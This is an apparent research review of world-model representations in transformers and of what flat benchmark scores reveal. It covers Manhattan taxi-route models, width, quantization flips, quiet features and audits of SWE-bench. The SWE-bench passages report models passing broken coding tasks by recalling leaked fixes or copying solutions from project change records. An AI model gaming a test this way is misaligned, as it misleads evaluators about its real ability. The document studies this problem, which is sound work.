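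The main experiment used a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or southwest. One transformer learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the next turns the three models predicted were legal.

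Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models kept track of their position over longer stretches. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The *compression* test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the model should accept the same ones. The *distinction* test uses two routes that lead to different situations and checks whether the model finds continuations that are legal after one but not the other. Precision is the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes.

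In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest. A route to the destination always remained.

| | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression precision | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction precision | 35% | 37% | 99% |
| Distinction recall | 20% | 24% | 100% |
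| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detours at 10% of turns | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The models in the last two columns both had 48 layers and a width of 1,600. They were almost equally good at predicting legal turns, but only one could cope with frequent detours. The difference came from their training data, so a large width does not guarantee a representation that works in unfamiliar situations.

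Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the model had not recovered the real map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internal vectors and reached a different conclusion. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from these vectors with at least 90% accuracy. They also replaced the vector for the taxi's current intersection with the vector for another one. For 94% of the intersections they inserted, the model made the move that suited the new location in more than half of the trials.

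A low compression score therefore doesn't prove that the map is missing. In 146 pairs of routes from that test, the model's vectors indicated the correct intersection at the end of both routes every time. Still, 94 of the pairs failed because of errors later, in the continuations.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to overlap between the vectors for different intersections. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the vector for the true intersection weakens and a similar one can become stronger. Such positions made up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the harder test, where they accounted for 57% of departures from the map. Strengthening the correct vector throughout the ride raised success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%, which supports this explanation.

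Intersections with the same legal turns tended to have similar vectors, so overlap did not always cause an error. If the model confused two of these intersections, its next turn was still legal. This is another reason to test behaviour before treating lower overlap as an improvement, since it matters which intersections overlap as well as how much.

The original criticism still holds for the model trained on shortest routes. The same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of its intersections, so the model had a poor map even though it predicted legal turns almost perfectly.

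### What the taxi models show about width

Beckmann and colleagues compared the random-walk model of width 1,600 with two models of width 384. All three have 48 layers and were trained on random walks. One of the narrower models has an extra training objective from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). This objective rewards hidden vectors that, together with the next token, make the next hidden vector predictable.

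| | Width 1,600 | Width 384 | Width 384 with extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified reliably | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Intersections whose inserted vector usually worked | 94.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Street connections recovered by a probe | 89.2% | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Test rides that stayed on real streets | 91.5% | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Success on detours | 63.1% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
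| Training tokens, including repeats | 4.7 billion | 28.4 billion | 28.4 billion |

The wide model scored higher than the ordinary narrow one on two of the three internal measures but did worse on both tests of behaviour. The narrow models trained on six times as many tokens, so this is not a fair test of width. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that the longer training may explain part of the narrow models' advantage.

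The two narrow models are easier to compare because they are the same size and had the same amount of training. With the extra objective, the probe recovered 13 percentage points more of the street connections, but success on detours rose by only one point. A large improvement in an internal score can therefore have little effect on behaviour, at least on the tests used here.

Choosing a score for the representation is also hard because different scores can move in opposite directions during training. Beckmann and colleagues trained another model of width 384 and measured it repeatedly. Between 45,000 and 300,000 updates, its success on detours rose from 59.5% to 77.0%, and the probe's score for street connections rose from 74.9% to 82.6%. A second measure of those connections inserts an intersection's vector, gives the model a turn and checks whether the correct next intersection is among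 the five whose signals grow most. That score fell from 56.1% to 32.2% over the same period.

An experimenter using only the second measure might have concluded that the map was deteriorating while the model was getting better at using it. Beckmann and colleagues suspect that the artificial prompt in this test became less suitable as the model changed how it used earlier positions, and they now prefer the probe.

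The share of intersections they could identify reliably rose only from 97.6% to 99.6% over the same period. Internal measures can level off too, and this one was already so close to its maximum that it could not rise much as behaviour improved.

### Testing reuse on many small tasks

A representation may do well on one new task only because that task happens to suit it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), another paper led by Vafa, proposes an *inductive-bias probe* that uses many tasks. The probe repeatedly fits a model to small artificial datasets consistent with a proposed world model, then examines how the model generalizes to new inputs.

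To test the taxi models, researchers could assign an arbitrary label to every intersection in each dataset and show the model the labels for a few routes. If the model organises routes by their current intersection, it should give the same label to other routes that end in the same place. If it groups intersections by their legal turns, it will tend to give the same label to different places that allow the same turns. Beckmann and colleagues report that the 2025 paper found evidence of this second kind of grouping in sequence models.

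This method would suit a width sweep because it tests whether models generalise according to a structure rather than whether a probe can find it. The experimenter should use the same small datasets for every width and tune the learning rate separately for each. Including tasks that don't depend on the proposed structure would also help. If wide models learn those faster as well, their advantage is general flexibility, not a better representation of the map.

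### Extra width as a way to make models interpretable

Bhalla and colleagues' results suggest that continuing to add width after accuracy has levelled off is a simple way to make a model easier to interpret. Without a test of robustness or transfer, though, the results show only that the extra width helps people inspect the agent, not that it improves the agent's performance. That benefit could still justify the extra width if it helped people find faults.

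Increasing the width from 6 to 30, roughly the range over which the order score kept rising, multiplies the number of weights in each square attention matrix by 25. This increase is trivial for a sorting agent but prohibitive for most large models.

Width can also make individual neurons harder to interpret. In Gilboa and Gur-Ari's wide image networks, the patterns that activated single neurons looked less like real images than they did in narrow networks, although directions that combined many neurons did correspond to recognisable images. Someone who inspects neurons one at a time would therefore prefer the narrow network.

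A direct test on the sorting agents would compare fully accurate agents of the same width. Their non-inversion shares vary between seeds, so the experimenter could check whether agents with higher shares tolerate more noise or lower precision. To test reuse, the experimenter could train a new last layer to choose among all 15 pairs of positions in a list of six, not just adjacent pairs. This should be easier for an agent with a single scale of values than for one that has learned separate comparisons.

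About 29 agents of one width would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the non-inversion share and behaviour, and 85 would be enough for a correlation of 0.3. If the share predicts behaviour at a fixed width, it measures something useful beyond accuracy. If the relationship appears only when agents of different widths are pooled, width may be affecting both without one causing the other.

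## Reading a flat benchmark score in a large model

A sorting agent that chooses a correct swap on every possible list cannot become more accurate. A flat benchmark score is weaker evidence that a large language model has solved its task. A benchmark uses a sample of questions or problems and marks the answers automatically, and its scores can stop rising for reasons that have little to do with what the models have learned. The sorting result is relevant only if the score is flat because the models have solved the task, so an investigator has to rule out other causes first.

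| Why the score is flat | How to check |
|---|---|
| The models have solved the task | See whether the few remaining failures come from marking errors |
| Some items are faulty | Ask experts to review the items that strong models keep failing |
| The models saw items during training | Compare scores on new, unpublished items of similar difficulty |
| Marking is all-or-nothing | Score parts of answers, or the probability of the correct answer |
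| The models follow a rule that cannot do better | Look for a pattern in the errors and write items that break the rule |

Charton's greatest-common-divisor models are an example of the last cause. In base 31, their accuracy stayed at about 61% at every model size until he changed the training data.

### Faulty and leaked items in coding tests

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It has to change the code without seeing the tests, and it solves the problem only if the new code passes all of them. Progress on this benchmark slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

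OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests require details that the description does not mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. In another 26, the tests check for extra functionality. For example, one description covers a single fault, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmers repaired at the same time. The remaining seven have other flaws.

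The 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% would have solved nearly every problem it could. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed. The other 362 problems may have the opposite flaw, with tests that accept a wrong repair.

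Leaked problems make this ceiling unreliable. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which is not an explicit requirement in the description. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their original fixes, in one case from the problem's ID number alone. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the whole six-month rise. This does not prove that leaks caused the rise, and OpenAI does not estimate how much leaks raised scores overall.

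OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers judged 34.1% broken in a separate review.

If no model could pass a broken task, scores could not exceed 72.6% by the first count or 65.9% by the second. The best model must therefore have passed many broken tasks. Tests that accept incomplete repairs explain some of these passes, but the reviews found this flaw in too few tasks to explain them all. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects'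 records of past changes. A score near 80% can therefore reflect both undeserved failures and passes.

### Equal scores with different answers

When two models each score 80% on a test, one can be right and the other wrong on up to 40% of the questions. This limit falls to 2% when both score 99% and to zero when both score 100%, so toy models with perfect scores can differ only in their margins and internals. Most benchmark scores leave much more room for hidden differences.

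Compression is a controlled example because the compressed copy comes from the same trained model as the original. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Across seven benchmarks, six quantization methods changed accuracy by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes the researchers call flips.

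Accuracy stays nearly level because wrong answers change more often than right ones. On MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions, one 4-bit quantization method changed 5% of Llama2-70b's right answers and 13% of its wrong ones. Suppose a model with these rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. It loses 30 of them and changes 52 of its 400 wrong answers. If the three other options were equally likely, about a third of those 52 would become right, and accuracy would fall by 1.3 percentage points. Dutta and colleagues note that the share that become right is usually higher, because the options are not equally likely. If half become right, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

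Wrong answers change more often because the model was less confident in them. In the same model, the gap in probability between the first and second choices averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) similarly reports that, in all six models tested, small edits to French questions turned right answers wrong mostly where this gap had been small.

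Average loss can hide changes too. Dutta and colleagues argue that random noise in the log-probabilities cancels out in the average, while the model's generated text gets worse. Rescaling the noisy probabilities to sum to 1 does raise the loss, but for normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the average rise is at most s²/2, or 0.005 for s = 0.1. In two-turn conversations, GPT-4 rated compressed models with many flips clearly below the originals.

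*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) explains why small disturbances affect answers more than average measures suggest. A disturbance of size ε changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, grows with ε². Reducing the divergence to a hundredth therefore reduces the number of flipped answers only to about a tenth.

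Total variation is easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the most likely token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation. If the average total variation is 4%, about 4% of the model's top choices have probably changed.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) measured flips in reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models or select the best of several responses. The researchers compressed each model to 4 bits and counted how often it changed which of two answers it preferred. These are some of the results for one method.

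| Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Preferences changed | For the worse : for the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 87.54% | 85.46% | 6.83% | 133 : 71 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 88.41% | 88.38% | 3.99% | 60 : 59 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 92.06% | 91.09% | 3.58% | 68 : 39 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 95.08% | 94.87% | 1.21% | 21 : 15 |

One way to model compression is as normally distributed noise added to the difference between two answers' scores. If that difference is m and the noise has standard deviation σ, the preference flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 31% when the difference is half σ, 16% at σ and 2.3% at 2σ. In the models tested, at least 89% of flips had a difference below 2σ. The formula predicted somewhat too many flips overall, but sometimes far too few for language models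 that judge answers by choosing between "A" and "B".

The share of preferences within 2σ of a tie fell from 24.9% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 7.0% in the largest. This resembles the growth of margins in toy models, but the larger reward models were also more accurate, so the comparison does not show that size adds stability when accuracy is equal.

Shewale and colleagues stress that a changed preference is not necessarily a worse one. They had the two versions of the 1-billion-parameter model select the best of 64 solutions to each maths problem in a set. The versions often selected different solutions (on 34.5% of problems according to the abstract, and on half according to the introduction), but the final answer changed on only 4.5% of problems.

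Restarting a model, changing its software, or changing how many inputs it processes together can flip answers even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes how Blagojevich and Sunderland account for this by counting only the flips beyond the number that such changes produce.

### Flat scores near the floor

A score can also stay low while a model learns parts of the solution, sometimes because the benchmark gives no credit for partly correct answers. If an answer has ten tokens and errors on them are independent, increasing the model's accuracy per token from 40% to 70% raises the share of fully correct answers only from 0.01% to 2.8%.

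On some tasks even the loss stays flat, although loss falls whenever a model assigns more probability to the correct answer. In binary addition, each digit of the answer depends on one digit from each number and the carry. If a model has computed that the carry and the first number's digit are both 1, the answer's digit is 0 when the second number's digit is 0, and 1 when it is 1. These are equally likely for random inputs, so a model that has computed only two of the three quantities can't predict the answer's digit better than chance.

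In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such hidden progress on ten tasks, including addition, multiplication and graph search. They trained 18,544 models and kept the one with the lowest loss at each compute budget. On six tasks, the loss fell slowly or not at all over a wide range of budgets, then dropped sharply.

Before the drop, probes could recover some intermediate quantities, such as early carries in addition, and they did better on these models than on untrained ones. Naidu and colleagues call these quantities quiet features. Other quantities became readable only during or after the drop.

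To test whether models used the quiet features, the researchers removed the direction each probe had found and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing a random direction. Removing the carry direction lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points more than removing a random one on 16-digit binary addition, and by 75 points more on 64-digit addition. Results for the first number's next digit were less consistent. Removing its direction had no effect at 16 digits, but lowered accuracy by 93 points at 32 digits and by 6 points at 64.

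The 2025 version of the study by Naidu and colleagues reports that the addition models had a loss below one billionth before the carry was removed. The removal therefore shows that successful models use the carry, but not that they already used it while the loss was flat. After the drop, the probes' loss rose again for many quiet features, which may mean that the models later represented those quantities differently. Naidu and colleagues leave open whether language models go through similar phases.

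### Can small models predict what larger ones will learn?

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) tracked internal changes in transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Their widths ranged from 128 to 1,024, and the larger ones had more layers. Each model learned eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, including copying, sorting and multiplication. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three consecutive checkpoints.

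The main internal measure was RankMe, which, like the participation ratio, estimates how many directions the hidden vectors spread over. It is the exponential of the entropy of the vectors' singular values, scaled to sum to 1.

RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then partly recovered. Accuracy on the hard tasks (addition, multiplication and remainders) usually did not reach 50% until later. For remainders, RankMe fell to about 2 at every model size, which would fit a circular arrangement of numbers. For multiplication, the lowest RankMe value was higher in larger models.

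Probes could often predict individual answer tokens before a model had learned the task, but Billa compared the probes' accuracy per token with the models' accuracy on whole answers. For multiplication in the smallest model, the probe got 76% of tokens right and the model got 44% of whole answers right. The answers have up to three digits, and three independent tokens at 76% would all be right 44% of the time, so the difference in scoring alone could explain this gap. It cannot easily explain the result for sorting five numbers, where the probe got 98% of tokens right and the model got only 34% of whole answers right.

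Log-probability, which is a smoother score, also showed progress earlier than accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint between its initial and final values 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. At that midpoint, accuracy was typically between 0% and 15%.

Billa then examined three Pythia language models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Ranking seven sets of test prompts by RankMe gave almost the same order in the smallest and largest models, with a rank correlation of 0.964. For six of the seven sets, RankMe's lowest value in the largest model was within 22% of its value in the smallest.

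According to Billa, this early warning is visible only when a task is hard relative to the model's capacity. A model learns easy tasks during the collapse itself, so there is no gap between the collapse and the learning. The Pythia evidence for a hard task comes from one logical-deduction test. In the largest model, RankMe on these prompts reached its minimum at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still 0% at step 10,000, then rose to 24% by step 50,000 and 50% by step 143,000.

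This order of events is weak evidence that the collapse is a warning sign, because it happens so early that it will almost always come before success on a task that takes thousands of steps to learn. The 410-million-parameter model went through the same collapse and recovery on the deduction prompts, but its accuracy peaked at 28% and fell back to 4%. In the small transformers, RankMe also did not predict which hard task a model would learn first. Billa's small models were therefore a better guide to the geometry of larger models than to their abilities.

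### How the sorting result compares with capability plateaus

Bhalla and colleagues compare their sorting result with capability plateaus in large models. The studies by Naidu and Billa support part of the comparison, because they also found internal changes while scores stayed flat. But those changes came before the models succeeded, whereas the sorting agents had already reached 100% accuracy, so no further internal change could raise it. A rising order score at that point is therefore not evidence that a large model with a flat score is about to gain an ability.

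The comparison also lacks a known target, because nobody knows what internal structure a model should have for a task such as repairing software. RankMe can be computed without a target, but a rise or fall in RankMe is not by itself an improvement. Feature counts depend on the tool. For example, Sarkar and Deka found more causal features in the same Gemma model when they used a larger dictionary.

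Researchers can test for a practical difference without knowing the right structure. They could choose two models of different sizes that score equally on newly written, carefully checked items, compress both in the same way, and compare how often their answers flip and how accurate they are on harder items. If the larger model flips less often and does better on the harder items, the models differ in a useful way that the flat score didn't show, though width may not be the cause.
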